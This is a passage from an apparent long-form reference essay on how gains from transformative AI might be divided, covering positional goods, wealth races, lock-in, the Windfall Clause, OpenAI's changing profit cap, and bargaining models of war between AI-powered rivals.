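A positional good is something whose worth depends on having more of it than others, such as first place in a contest or the house with the best view in town. If everyone became a thousand times richer, there would still be only one house with the best view. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought paper by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, mentions people who might want more galaxy-sized works of art than their rivals have.

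Power over other people is positional too. America and China can both get better at curing diseases or moving asteroids, but they can't both make the other back down in the same dispute. In 2025 Trump set unchallenged dominance as America's aim, and only one country can have that, however much both grow.

Drexler's case for a fair split becomes much weaker if the parties care about rank. In the earlier example, A had logarithmic utility and should have accepted up to a 7.8% risk of failure to get 90% of a thousandfold surplus instead of half. Suppose A also cares, with equal weight, about the logarithm of the ratio between its resources and B's. An equal split adds nothing to this part of A's utility, while 90% makes A nine times as rich as B. If failure returned both sides to their starting positions, A should now accept a risk of up to 29%. If A cared only about the ratio, it would lose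 nothing by trying for 90%, because failure would leave the two sides equal, just as a fair split would.

Security is only partly positional. How much a country needs for its defence depends on what its neighbours have, but two neighbours can both be safe if defending takes fewer resources than attacking. Stone guesses that in a war between stars, a defender would need only a fifth of the attacker's resources. If that were true of two countries, both would be safe as long as neither had more than five sixths of their combined resources. But if a defender needed five times the attacker's resources, a country would be safe only if it had at least five sixths of the total, so they could never both be safe.

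Stone's reasons for expecting defence to be easier don't apply on Earth. He points out that an attack would take years to travel between stars, and that the attacker would then wait just as long to learn whether it had succeeded, while the defender could repair the damage. Countries within missile range of each other wouldn't have that protection. Until people know which weapons AI will make cheap, governments can't be sure that defending will cost less than attacking.

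### Competing before the surplus arrives

If people's wealth when transformative AI arrives determines what they get afterwards, they have a reason to start competing now. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, built a model of this. Its households are all identical, and they know that transformative AI may arrive but not when. When it does, productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year and AI takes over all human work. Wages then go to whoever controls the AI workers, and each household's permanent share of them depends on how rich it was at that moment:

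l = (k / K)^λ

Here, l is a household's number of AI workers compared with the average, k is its wealth, K is average wealth, and λ measures how strongly wealth affects l. If λ is 0, every household gets the same number. If λ is 1, a household that is 10% richer than the rest gets 10% more AI workers, and if λ is 2, it gets 21% more.

Maresca took the chance of AI arriving in each year from two sets of forecasts, one by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and one from the forecasting site Metaculus. The table gives the interest rates in the model's first year.

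| How much wealth matters | One-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (λ = 0) | 3.05% | 3.07% | 7.21% | 5.66% |
| In proportion (λ = 1) | 9.85% | 16.34% | 12.22% | 12.47% |
| Very strongly (λ = 4) | 10.87% | 18.51% | 13.29% | 15.44% |

Interest rates rise because only capital, such as machines and buildings, counts towards a household's share of AI workers. A household that lends its money gives up a chance to increase its share, so it demands more interest. At first, households save around 80% of economic output. When λ is 0, they instead live partly off their capital for the first 5 to 12 years because they expect to be much richer later.

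The households gain nothing by competing. Since they are identical, they all save the same amount, and each ends up with the share it would have had anyway. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off.

These households have logarithmic utility, but it doesn't restrain them as it restrained A in Drexler's example. A could lose a vast fortune by fighting, whereas a household doesn't run that risk by saving more than its neighbours.

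The model assumes that wealth at arrival fixes everyone's share for good, so it can't be evidence that this would happen. Maresca also holds the total amount of labour constant, so one household's gain is always another's loss. In reality, people could build more chips and run more AI workers, and latecomers might catch up. The model's households also care about next year almost as much as this year, which makes a permanent share extremely valuable to them. Maresca calls the savings rates extreme and expects borrowing limits and differences in belief to moderate them. The model does show how hard people might compete if they thought the arrival of AI was their last chance to improve their position. A government that believed this about countries would have a similar reason to buy chips and build data centres early, even if its rivals cancelled out the advantage by doing the same.

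### Values that are never satisfied

Someone with satiable values, such as wanting a long and comfortable life among friends, can get nearly everything he wants from modest resources. Bostrom calls such goals resource-satiable. For someone with linear values, twice the resources are twice as good. Wanting as many happy people as possible to exist is a linear value, and so is wanting as many statues of oneself as possible.

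Most people probably have some of each, and Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that greater wealth makes the linear ones more important. Suppose a woman's utility is the logarithm of what she spends on herself, plus a thousandth of what she spends on a linear cause, with both amounts in multiples of today's income. She spends everything on herself until she is a thousand times richer, so anyone who studied her before then would think she cared only about herself. After that, every extra dollar goes to the cause, which receives 99.9% of her money by the time she is a million times richer.

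This makes happiness surveys a poor guide to how people would behave with a very large surplus. If A had the same values as this woman and the total grew a millionfold, it should accept up to a 44% risk of failure to get 90% of it instead of 50%. With purely logarithmic utility, it should accept only 4%.

The linear cause may not be generous. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention people who might collect galaxies or want thousands of blissful copies of themselves. They estimate billionaires give away about 6% of what their wealth could earn each year, which is weak evidence that even very rich people don't turn mainly to charity.

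People who want nothing for themselves may also care a lot about who wins. Someone who believes computer programs could one day suffer might not mind being poor, but would want whoever controls the galaxies to share this concern. If half of the galaxies went to people who didn't care about such suffering, half of what this person hoped for could be lost. Other people want to rule something out everywhere, so they wouldn't be satisfied with controlling only part of the galaxies. An opponent of slavery, for example, would not be content with a thousand free star systems if there were slaves in another.

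### When early choices become permanent

Lock-in happens when early choices become permanent. In the past, a winner's opponents could hope that he wouldn't last, because rulers died, their heirs changed course, and rebels or foreign armies overthrew their governments. AI systems don't grow old, so they could go on enforcing a founder's instructions after his death, and Forethought expects superintelligence to make contracts that nobody can break. Some decisions about space would also be irreversible, because nobody could catch up with probes that had left at close to the speed of light.

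Stone guesses that there is about a 70% chance that competition on Earth will decide the long-term future, a 30% chance that competition for the Sun's energy will, and almost no chance that later races to other stars will. These numbers are only his impressions, but if they are even roughly right, most of the important decisions would come soon after powerful AI arrives, before the people making them have had much time to think.

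*How to make the future better* suggests that new institutions should expire unless their members renew them. Intelsat, the American-led organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, began with interim agreements. Negotiations on permanent agreements started five years later, and those agreements came into force four years after that. MacAskill thinks the temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join. An expiry date protects those countries only if no member has become strong enough to ignore it by then, and in an economy that doubles every year, a member could become that strong within nine years.

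### Would different winners end up agreeing?

Perhaps it would not matter who made the permanent choices, because any winner would come to want much the same future after enough thought and good advice. Moorhouse and MacAskill found that a surprising number of people who read their drafts believed this even of a global dictator. The view has some merit. People with very different outlooks agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. Many of their disagreements are really about facts, such as what would happen if a country legalised euthanasia, and a superintelligent adviser could help with those. In much of the world, attitudes to slavery and to women have also changed in the same direction.

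Moorhouse and MacAskill think most of this agreement would not survive abundance. People with different aims all want health and wealth because these are useful for almost any aim. Once they had plenty of both, they would turn to their separate aims. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they prefer would both cure diseases today. With enough power, the first might create beings who feel constant bliss and hardly want anything, which the second would consider a terrible waste. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and small differences between their views could grow as they do more, just as two people walking in slightly different directions are still close after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

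Good advice would help only a winner who wanted it. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to achieve their aims, not whether those aims are wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that if there is a moral truth independent of what anyone thinks, it may be so strange that people who learned it would not want to act on it. If there is no such truth, people who start with different values could reflect perfectly and still reach different conclusions.

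The second half of this dilemma is stronger. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that agreement is more likely if there is a moral truth to find, and people have sometimes changed their lives for very demanding moral ideas. But a dictator could refuse to listen, and nobody could make him.

How much these disagreements matter depends on what someone hopes for. MacAskill estimates that if humanity survives, the future will on average be worth only 5 to 10% of what it could be. His estimate relies on an earlier claim in his series that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best one. That may well be true for people with linear values, who lose almost everything if others use the galaxies for something else. But someone who mainly wants an end to poverty, disease and fear could be happy with almost any decent winner. Alexander seems to judge winners by a similar standard, which helps explain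 why he is relaxed about whether Xi, Biden or Zuckerberg comes first.

Lack of agreement also doesn't show that people should want their own country to win. If people's values diverge after reflection as much as Moorhouse and MacAskill expect, two Americans could end up disagreeing with each other as much as either disagrees with a Chinese official. They give the example of two people who both think worship matters most but worship different gods. These two have almost nothing to offer each other, while someone who cares mainly about nature might get along with either of them. A winner's nationality is a better guide to whether they would let people speak freely and vote than to what they would value after reflection. Those freedoms would matter a great deal in the first years, and perhaps for longer if they gave people the chance to reflect before anything became permanent.

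### Competition that continues after arrival

All this assumes that one party wins. If several parties finish the race with powerful AI, they may have to keep competing. In *Can goodness compete?*, a talk from July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked what that competition would do to their values.

If every party's AI serves it faithfully, human workers would still be unable to compete with AI, but human values might survive, just as parents can protect their children by hiring a guard who is stronger than they are. This hope depends on what the AI researcher Paul Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that if a ruthless rival finds a good way to gain resources, people with better values can copy it and use the resources for something better.

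Copying a rival's strategy doesn't work if having other aims is a handicap. Carlsmith imagines "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. When they reach a galaxy, they burn it to get to the next one slightly sooner. Anyone who wanted to live in that galaxy could not do the same without destroying it. In an ordinary arms race, both sides would prefer to spend less and might agree to do so, but locusts don't want to consume less. Carlsmith also mentions less extreme handicaps, such as refusing to lie or exploit others, having fragile human bodies to protect, and stopping to ask whether a plan is right.

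Armstrong and Sandberg's figures suggest that being willing to waste resources would not be much of an advantage in space. Going from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light takes about three and a half times as much energy and adds less than 1% to a probe's speed. Across a billion light years, the faster probe would still arrive about nine million years earlier, which could be decisive if the first to arrive can keep what it finds. But if a launch uses only a few hours of the sun's output, more careful parties could use the extra energy too and still have nearly all their resources left for other purposes.

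Delay is a more serious handicap. One commenter on the talk pointed out that a race to launch probes would favour people who don't stop to reflect. If everyone's probes already travel as fast as the technology allows, a party that spends a century thinking before it launches will reach every destination a century later than it could have.

Being late would matter less if a stronger party could take a galaxy from its first owner, but then nobody could feel secure. If defence is easier than attack, early arrivals would keep what they had, even against the locusts. A commenter on the talk estimates that there is about an 80% chance that defence is easier, and that leaving locusts completely alone would therefore lose only about 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith says he often hears people claim to be confident about wars in space, which surprises him.

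He is also unsure how bad a world of locusts would be. They would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and anything that intelligent might be conscious. He thinks the result might resemble nature today, with good and bad in it, but it might also contain nothing of value or a great deal of suffering.

The obvious remedy is to forbid creating agents like these, or to limit how fast anyone may expand, reproduce or build weapons. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would need a good deal of this, but it frightens him. An authority that could enforce such limits everywhere might become a tyranny, or prevent people from learning and changing at all. It would also have to survive its own internal conflicts, and he doubts anyone could design one that would. The limits would be easiest to enforce while everyone was still in the solar system, so people who want them have a reason to care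 who is in charge before the first probes leave.

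## Would a winner share the gains?

If AI made world output a thousand times larger, a winner who gave away 1% of it would give everyone else ten times what the world produces today, or roughly $140,000 a year for each person now alive. In an economy that doubled every year, the gift would delay the winner's growth by about five days.

A winner could share a lot without being more generous than rich countries are today. Their governments have recently given about 0.3% of national income in foreign aid. If world output grew a thousandfold, 0.3% of it would be three times today's world output. But countries don't always keep giving the same share as they get richer. The United States gave a larger share of its income in aid in the 1960s, when it was much poorer.

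The Marshall Plan is a more encouraging example. After the Second World War, the United States had by far the strongest economy, and for about four years it gave western Europe, including former enemies, a little over 1% of its output. It did this partly out of decency and partly because American leaders feared that poor countries would turn communist, a motive that a winner with no rivals left would not have.

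Sharing can also make the winner less secure. A country that received several times today's world output could spend part of it on weapons or on its own AI. A winner worried about this might give away medicines and houses but not chips or factories. Recipients would then have to stay on good terms with the winner.

### What rulers gain from other people's prosperity

The economist Mancur Olson argued that even a selfish ruler has reason to let his subjects prosper, because he lives off what they produce. Olson called this stake in their output an "encompassing interest". Suppose people produce 100 units when the ruler takes nothing, and one unit less for every percentage point of tax. If he takes 90%, they produce 10 units and he gets 9. If he takes half, they produce 50 and he gets 25. He will also pay for a road that costs one unit if it adds more than two units to output, since he collects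 half of the increase.

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, applies the idea to a superintelligence that cares nothing for people but wants what they make. The same reasoning works for a human ruler whose superintelligence obeys him, provided he is patient, as a winner sure of his position could be. A ruler who expects to lose power next month does best by taking everything now.

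Thompson describes other protections. If people can move to a rival's territory, each ruler has to take less to keep them. If they can't leave and the ruler has no long-term interest in them, they can refuse to produce more than they need to survive until he pays in advance. Thompson concludes that people do very badly only when they can't punish the ruler, can't escape and face a ruler who doesn't think ahead.

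All of these protections except punishment require people to have something the ruler wants. In Thompson's example, the superintelligence needs zinc that people own. If machines could find and mine zinc more cheaply than people, a threat to stop work would achieve nothing. In the tax example, suppose the ruler's machines produce another 100,000 units. The 25 units he collects from his subjects are now about 0.025% of his income, so he would lose almost nothing if they stopped working, and he might prefer to have their land. A very large surplus lets the ruler share while giving up little, but it also removes Olson's reason for him to share.

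That reason has not always been enough, even for rulers who needed their subjects. Stalin's government relied on farmers to pay for Soviet industry, yet in 1932 and 1933 it took so much grain from Ukraine that millions of people starved.

### What oil states do with their money

Some governments already get most of their income from a resource that takes few people to produce. Kuwait and Qatar use their oil and gas income to give their citizens free health care and well-paid government jobs, and they don't tax wages. Norway has saved more than a trillion dollars for present and future Norwegians. Equatorial Guinea became one of the richest countries in Africa per person after it found oil, but most people stayed poor while the president's family bought mansions abroad.

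Rulers who don't depend on taxes may still share the gains. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, so its voters could insist on benefiting from it. Kuwait and Qatar are not democracies, but they have few citizens and a lot of money, so generosity costs their rulers little and helps keep them popular. Political scientists disagree about whether oil makes dictatorship more likely, partly because bad government may keep a country's other industries from growing and so leave it dependent on oil.

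The generous oil states are a less reassuring example for foreigners. Most people who live in Kuwait and Qatar are migrant workers, and they receive far less than citizens do. Elected governments also put their own voters first. If AI took most American jobs, the people who lost them could vote for a party that promised them a share of the gains, but people in Bangladesh can't vote in American elections.

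Oil rulers also still need soldiers and police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. A ruler with obedient AI systems might not need them, and would then have less reason to stay popular. Voters would likewise have less power over their leaders if the army no longer depended on people willing to enforce the law. For both reasons, oil states probably give too hopeful a picture of what people could expect from a winner.

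### What other countries could bargain with

Countries that don't build the best AI may still make things its owners need. The Netherlands has ASML, and South Korean companies make much of the memory that advanced chips use. Germany and Japan have factories full of specialised equipment. An AI might design a cancer drug in an afternoon, but somebody would still have to test it on patients and build a plant to make it.

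These countries, often called middle powers, could trade such things for a share of the gains. For example, a government might offer to build data centres quickly for American AI companies if they promised to sell their best models there as soon as they sold them in the United States. A deal with the companies could also survive a quarrel with Washington better than a treaty would, because the companies would want to protect their investments and would lobby against any attempt to cut the country off.

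The United States would still have more leverage. It could threaten tariffs, stop sharing intelligence or withhold chips. American investors could also buy important factories before the countries that own them realise what they will be worth. In the longer run, robots might build equivalent factories on American soil. A middle power's leverage is therefore temporary, and the country would need to trade it for something that lasts, such as part ownership of the AI companies or a large stock of chips that it controls. Countries that mainly export clothes or coffee have much less to trade, and they would depend on the winner's generosity or on promises it had already made.

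### Do the likely winners clear a low bar?

Whether a winner would share the gains depends on who is in charge when the technology arrives and who succeeds them. Alexander may be right that Xi, Biden and Zuckerberg all meet the low standard of decency he set on Astral Codex Ten, but Biden has already left office. If each leader has a 95% chance of meeting that standard, the chance that ten successive leaders all meet it is about 60%.

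The way people reach the top makes this worse. Someone who badly wants power will work harder for it and may be more willing to lie or betray colleagues. A race could add to the effect, because a developer who stops to make a system safe, or shares what it has learned, is less likely to finish first. But elections, boards and courts remove some dangerous people. Wanting power is also different from wanting to hurt others, and some very ambitious people have been generous once they had power.

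It is also hard to predict how people would behave without any restraint. Xi has to consider his party, Zuckerberg has to obey the law, and an American president may lose the next election. They have acted under these pressures so far, so their conduct is limited evidence of what they would do if nobody could ever remove them.

A small minority of people enjoy cruelty or feel almost no concern for others, and some of them become rulers. At a party meeting in 1979, Saddam Hussein had the names of supposed traitors read out and the men led away one by one while he smoked a cigar. A large surplus would not make such a ruler less dangerous, since he would have more ways to hurt people and would not need to keep them productive. Alexander excludes this case by assuming that the winner is not a sadist.

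Dividing control among several winners would make some sharing more likely, but it would also make it more likely that a cruel person held some control. Suppose there were three controllers, each with an independent 90% chance of being decent. The chance that at least one was decent would be 99.9%, and a gift of 1% from that one alone would exceed three times today's world output. But the chance that at least one was not decent would be 27%, compared with 10% for a single winner.

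The bar is also too low to show that a winner would share the gains. Alexander's three examples might all leave people alone, but that doesn't mean they would pay for strangers' houses and medicine.

### The Windfall Clause

One way to depend less on the winner's character is to get companies to promise to share the gains before anyone has won. Promising part of an enormous profit to everyone else costs a company little while its chance of earning that profit is small.

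*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), written at Oxford University's Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes a contract that would bind an AI company to donate part of its profits if they reached a level no company has ever earned. The suggested threshold is about 1% of gross world product, the combined output of all countries. The sample donation scale works like income tax, with each rate applying only to the profits inside its band.

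| Yearly profits as a share of gross world product | Share of profits in this band that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A company that made $5 trillion in profit in a world economy of $268 trillion would owe about $488 billion, just under 10% of its profits. If its profits were half of gross world product, it would owe 44% of them. If world output were also a thousand times today's, that donation would be 218 times what the world produces now.

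The small payments in the second band are partly meant to get companies used to paying and to make it harder for them to claim later that they never intended to be bound. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, the oil company Saudi Aramco was the only company earning enough to reach even this band.

*The Windfall Clause* estimates what the promise would cost a company in 2019 that had a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion every year from 2060. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the expected cost is $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. (This estimate multiplies by 0.9 for each year of delay. The more usual method, dividing by 1.1, gives about $1.1 billion.) The low cost matters legally because American company directors must act in the company's interests, and courts judge a promise by its expected cost when the directors made it. As the windfall becomes more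 likely, the promise becomes more expensive and harder to justify to shareholders.

O'Keefe and colleagues think American courts would treat the clause as binding, and they suggest ways to prevent evasion. For instance, the clause could count the profits of all subsidiaries together, so that a company could not hide a windfall in a subsidiary that had never signed. Nor could a company avoid the clause by selling the AI to an outsider, because the sale price would count as profit.

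English law may be less helpful. A law student argues in *England & Wales & Windfalls* that the usual damages for breach of contract probably wouldn't compensate the recipients properly, which could make the clause unenforceable in practice. In *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, the student recommends that an experienced barrister check this.

A company rich enough to owe the money might ignore a court's ruling. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that it could bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers, or have much better lawyers. They suggest giving the recipients part ownership of the company and access to any AI that would help the company in court. These measures could help if the company still respected the law, but if it had a decisive strategic advantage, they would work only if it chose to honor them.

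The clause also has gaps that better drafting might not fill. It covers only companies, so a government that won the race would owe nothing. Twenty companies could each earn 0.9% of gross world product, 18% in total, and together donate less than 1% of their profits. A company that used its AI to gain power instead of profit would owe little. Even a company that paid in full would keep control of the technology, and the paper proposing the clause deliberately leaves the question of control for later.

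Taxes would avoid some of these problems, and O'Keefe and colleagues would welcome them. But governments usually spend tax revenue on their own citizens, while money paid under the clause could go anywhere.

Fear of taxes or nationalisation might also persuade companies to sign. During the Second World War, Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made so much money from uranium for the atomic bomb that it began to worry about criticism and nationalisation. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money for the welfare of the colony. The governor refused it because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

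### How a promise to share could make a race safer

A promise to share might also change how companies behave before anyone wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a clause to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race, in which companies can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

In the model, winning safely is worth 1 to a company and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Enmity, e, measures how bad a company finds a rival's victory, from 0 (as good as its own) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). Bova and colleagues add τ, the share of the prize that the winner must donate, and d, a similar measure of how much companies dislike seeing the money go to good causes. If d is 0, companies value donating the money as much as keeping it.

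The winner keeps part of the prize and gets some satisfaction from the rest, so a safe victory is now worth 1 − τd. The losers also value the donations, and therefore have less reason to mind losing. The companies behave as if their enmity had fallen to

e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τd)

Competitors take more care when they have less to lose by coming second. In the version of the model where everyone knows how capable the others are, the leader's chance of avoiding disaster equals its lead in capability divided by the competitors' enmity (how much they lose by coming second), up to 100%.

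Suppose the lead is 0.25, enmity (e) is 0.5 and d is 0.4. Without a clause, the leader accepts a 50% chance of disaster. If the companies pledge 62.5% of the prize, enmity falls to 0.25 and the risk disappears. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.75, even though it gives most of the prize away, and its rival's from 0.25 to 0.56.

Companies might also sign before they know who will lead. In the standard example of Bova and colleagues, two companies have capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2, and e is again 0.5. Their formulas give a 23% chance of disaster without a clause. Pledging the whole prize reduces this to zero, and both companies gain by signing as long as d is no higher than about 0.4. With five companies, the chance of disaster without a clause is 45%, and they gain by signing even if d is 0.67. At that value, each company would rather have a rival keep the prize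 than donate it, but would still accept the clause because the race is so dangerous.

The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so a single company that refused, or a government in the race, would stop it from taking effect. For the clause to work, the companies must also expect the winner to pay.

Bova and colleagues' formulas suggest that a company that had pledged everything would often want to withdraw once it learned it was ahead. When d is 0.4, the leader gets 0.6 under a full pledge. It would do better without the pledge if it expected to avoid disaster more than 60% of the time anyway, which happens in about 72% of cases in the two-company example. Bova and colleagues argue that companies would rarely want to withdraw at that stage, but they test whether companies would accept some new clause, which is easier because a new clause could ask for a smaller share.

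The model also ends when somebody wins. By then the winner has already benefited from a safer race, and it gains nothing more by paying. The result therefore supports signing an enforceable clause, but doesn't show that such a clause is possible.

### What happened to OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI once made a promise similar to the Windfall Clause, and O'Keefe and colleagues mentioned it as a precedent. In March 2019, OpenAI (2019), which had begun as a nonprofit, announced that it needed billions of dollars and had created a "capped-profit" company to raise them. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in. The nonprofit would receive everything above the caps, and it also controlled the new company. OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors, and said that if it succeeded it would create far more value than it owed to investors and employees.

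OpenAI said in the same announcement that it "may update our implementation as the world changes". *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites press reports from 2023 that the cap was due to rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would exceed 600 times after ten years. OpenAI had not publicly acknowledged the change when the post appeared.

In October 2025, OpenAI replaced the system. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) announced that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would keep control of the company and own shares in it worth about $130 billion, and would receive more if the company reached a certain valuation. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes these as ordinary shares, with any rise in the company's value benefiting all shareholders proportionally. Microsoft received 27% of the company, and Fortune (2025) reported that the deal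 removed long-standing restrictions on raising capital. By May 2026, the foundation's stake was roughly 26%, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Wants To Go Public*.

For a charity, owning ordinary shares is better than capping other investors' returns if the company does fairly well, but much worse if it does spectacularly well. Suppose, for illustration, that the caps had allowed investors and employees $1 trillion in total before the nonprofit received anything. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, the nonprofit would have been entitled to nothing under the caps, while 26% of the shares would be worth about $220 billion. But if the company came to be worth $100 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $99 trillion under the caps, compared with $26 trillion from the shares. The nonprofit would do equally well under either arrangement if the company were worth about $1.35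 trillion.

The change gave the foundation real money sooner, in exchange for most of what it would have received from a windfall. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the foundation made about $41 million in grants in 2025, though it has committed $25 billion to areas such as health and protection against the risks of AI. If OpenAI won a race to transformative AI, the foundation's 26% stake would still be far more than the 1% that would make everyone else rich.

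The history of the cap is only one case, but it fits O'Keefe and colleagues' warning that a promise becomes harder to keep as the windfall gets closer. It also shows a weakness in OpenAI's arrangement. The nonprofit was entitled to the excess profits and also controlled the company that would owe them, so no independent party had both a right to the money and a reason to insist on it.

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued over its move away from its nonprofit origins. *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026) reports that the case failed because he had sued too late. The decision therefore didn't settle whether OpenAI had been free to change its promises, and Musk's lawyer said he would appeal. In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and returns on those shares will have no cap.

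## Could rivals who each control powerful AI make a deal and keep it?

A court may be able to make a company keep a promise to share, at least while the company still obeys courts, but no court can enforce a deal between the United States and China. If both had powerful AI, an agreement about how to divide the gains would last only as long as each side preferred it to the alternatives, which include war.

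### Why a better deal than war always exists

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why countries fight when they could settle on the likely outcome and avoid the destruction.

In his example, two countries can divide $100 by agreement or fight over it. Fighting costs each country $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning the whole $100, so it is worth $30 to each on average. Both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. In general, if A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost A and B fractions c_A and c_B of the prize's value, both prefer any deal that gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B.

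The range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting is wider if they dislike risk, as anyone with diminishing marginal utility does. They would then prefer some peaceful split even if fighting destroyed nothing and used no resources, because half for certain is better than an even chance of everything or nothing.

Fearon argues that a conflict of interest isn't enough to explain why countries fight. Something must also have kept them from finding a deal or trusting it.

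### What gets in the way

Leaders may know things about their own strength that their rivals don't. If both countries in the example are certain they would win, each values fighting at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy them both. In 1904, Russian leaders refused to compromise with Japan because they were confident of beating it. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance of winning if it attacked at once, and he had much better intelligence about Russia than the Russians had about Japan. Japan couldn't correct the Russians' mistake by telling them about its army, because they would have had no reason to believe what it said, and explaining how it planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

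A government with a powerful AI system would have the same difficulty. If it proved that its AI could break into a rival's command network, the rival would repair the network. Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks such uncertainty is the main danger of the AGI race. She argues that a long period when nobody knows what the others can do would be more dangerous than AGI itself, and that a faster, more open race might be safer.

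Some prizes are also hard to divide. France and Prussia went to war in 1870 after a dispute about which prince would become king of Spain. In principle the candidates could have taken turns, but nobody would have accepted that. First place among the great powers is a similar prize. Fearon notes that Mafia bosses have drawn lots for construction contracts to avoid fighting over them, and Powell (2006) builds on this idea in *War as a Commitment Problem*. Two countries could hold a lottery with the same odds as a war, and both would be better off because they would avoid the destruction. But the loser might refuse the result and fight. Powell concludes that even when the prize is indivisible, the real obstacle is that the two countries can't commit themselves to keeping a deal.

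Rivals who each control powerful AI face a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side can't bind itself to keep it. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than risk a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise not to shoot. Weapons that greatly favour whoever attacks first put countries in the same position.

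A commitment problem also arises when one country is growing stronger than another. Before the First World War, German leaders feared the growth of Russia's army. Russia could have promised not to push too hard against Germany's ally Austria-Hungary in the Balkans, but it would have had little reason to keep the promise once it was stronger. Fearon thinks this problem made Germany more willing to risk war but didn't cause the war by itself. In his model, a declining country fights because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" later, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked.

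Better information doesn't solve this problem. Powell points out that British leaders became more willing to fight in 1939 as they learned more about what Hitler wanted. Likewise, if a government fears that its rival is about to pull ahead for good, clearing up the ambiguity that concerns Kreps could confirm that fear and prompt an attack.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's analysis to AI and predicts that commitment problems will be the more serious cause of war. Like Hendrycks and his co-authors, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a bid for superintelligence would give rivals a strong reason to attack, but they conclude that racing is self-defeating.

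### How a coming surplus can make war more tempting

In Fearon's and Powell's models, rivals divide the same amount in every period, but with advanced AI there might be far more to divide later. The following example and its variations are original to this reference.

Two rivals have an output of 1 to divide today and S later. One of them is declining. It would win a war now with probability q but a later war only with probability q', because its rival's AI is improving faster. War destroys a fraction d of everything, including later output, and the winner takes the rest. To keep the peace, the rising side can offer all of today's output. Later, the declining side will get only what its strength secures, which is q'S. It does better on average by fighting now if

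q(1 − d)(1 + S) > 1 + q'S

When S is very large, today's output hardly matters, and the condition becomes

q(1 − d) > q'

Suppose the declining side has a 50% chance of winning now and a 10% chance later.

| Later output, compared with today's | War now pays if it destroys less than |
|---|---|
| The same | Never pays |
| 2 times | 20% |
| 10 times | 64% |
| 100 times | 78% |
| 1,000 times | 80% |

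If output stays the same, the rising side can keep the peace by giving the declining side some of what exists today. But if output is about to grow a thousandfold, even everything that exists today is tiny compared with the share the declining side will lose by waiting. A coming surplus can therefore make a first strike more tempting. In Drexler's argument for a fair split, abundance made A more careful because A could safely have half of it, but the declining side has no such secure share.

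A deal that both sides prefer to war still exists. If later output is 1,000 and war would destroy half of everything, fighting is worth about 250 to each side. Both would prefer a peace that gives the declining side anything between 25% and 75% of later output. But by the time that output arrives, the rising side will need to give the declining side only 10%, so it can't credibly promise 25%.

The 80% figure depends on how the two sides would bargain later. The example gives the declining side exactly q'S, but in Fearon's model the rising side makes the demands and keeps everything saved by avoiding a later war. On that assumption, the declining side should fight now even if war would destroy 99% of everything. If the declining side keeps all the savings instead, as in one of Powell's models, it should fight only if war would destroy less than 29%. A large surplus makes war more attractive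 in all three versions, but by very different amounts.

Doubt about the future makes war now less attractive. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that America's rivals may not be sure that AI can give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use one to threaten their survival. If a rival gives each of these a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, it gives all three together a 12.5% chance. Suppose its chance of winning a war is 50% now, and would fall to 10% later if all three are true but stay at 50% otherwise. Its average chance of winning later is then 45%, so war now would be worthwhile only if it destroyed less than 10% of everything at stake.

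The example also fits nuclear powers badly, because an all-out war between them could leave no winner. A government that feared decline would probably be more tempted by a limited attack on its rival's data centres, which might restore the balance with much less risk to itself. Researchers disagree widely about how likely such attacks are. Patell and Guest place the estimates of Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and those of Zachary Burdette and his co-authors at the low end. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Hiwot Demelash study which conditions would make a preventive war more or less likely, rather than assuming that a race must lead to one.

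### If most of the surplus is worth little

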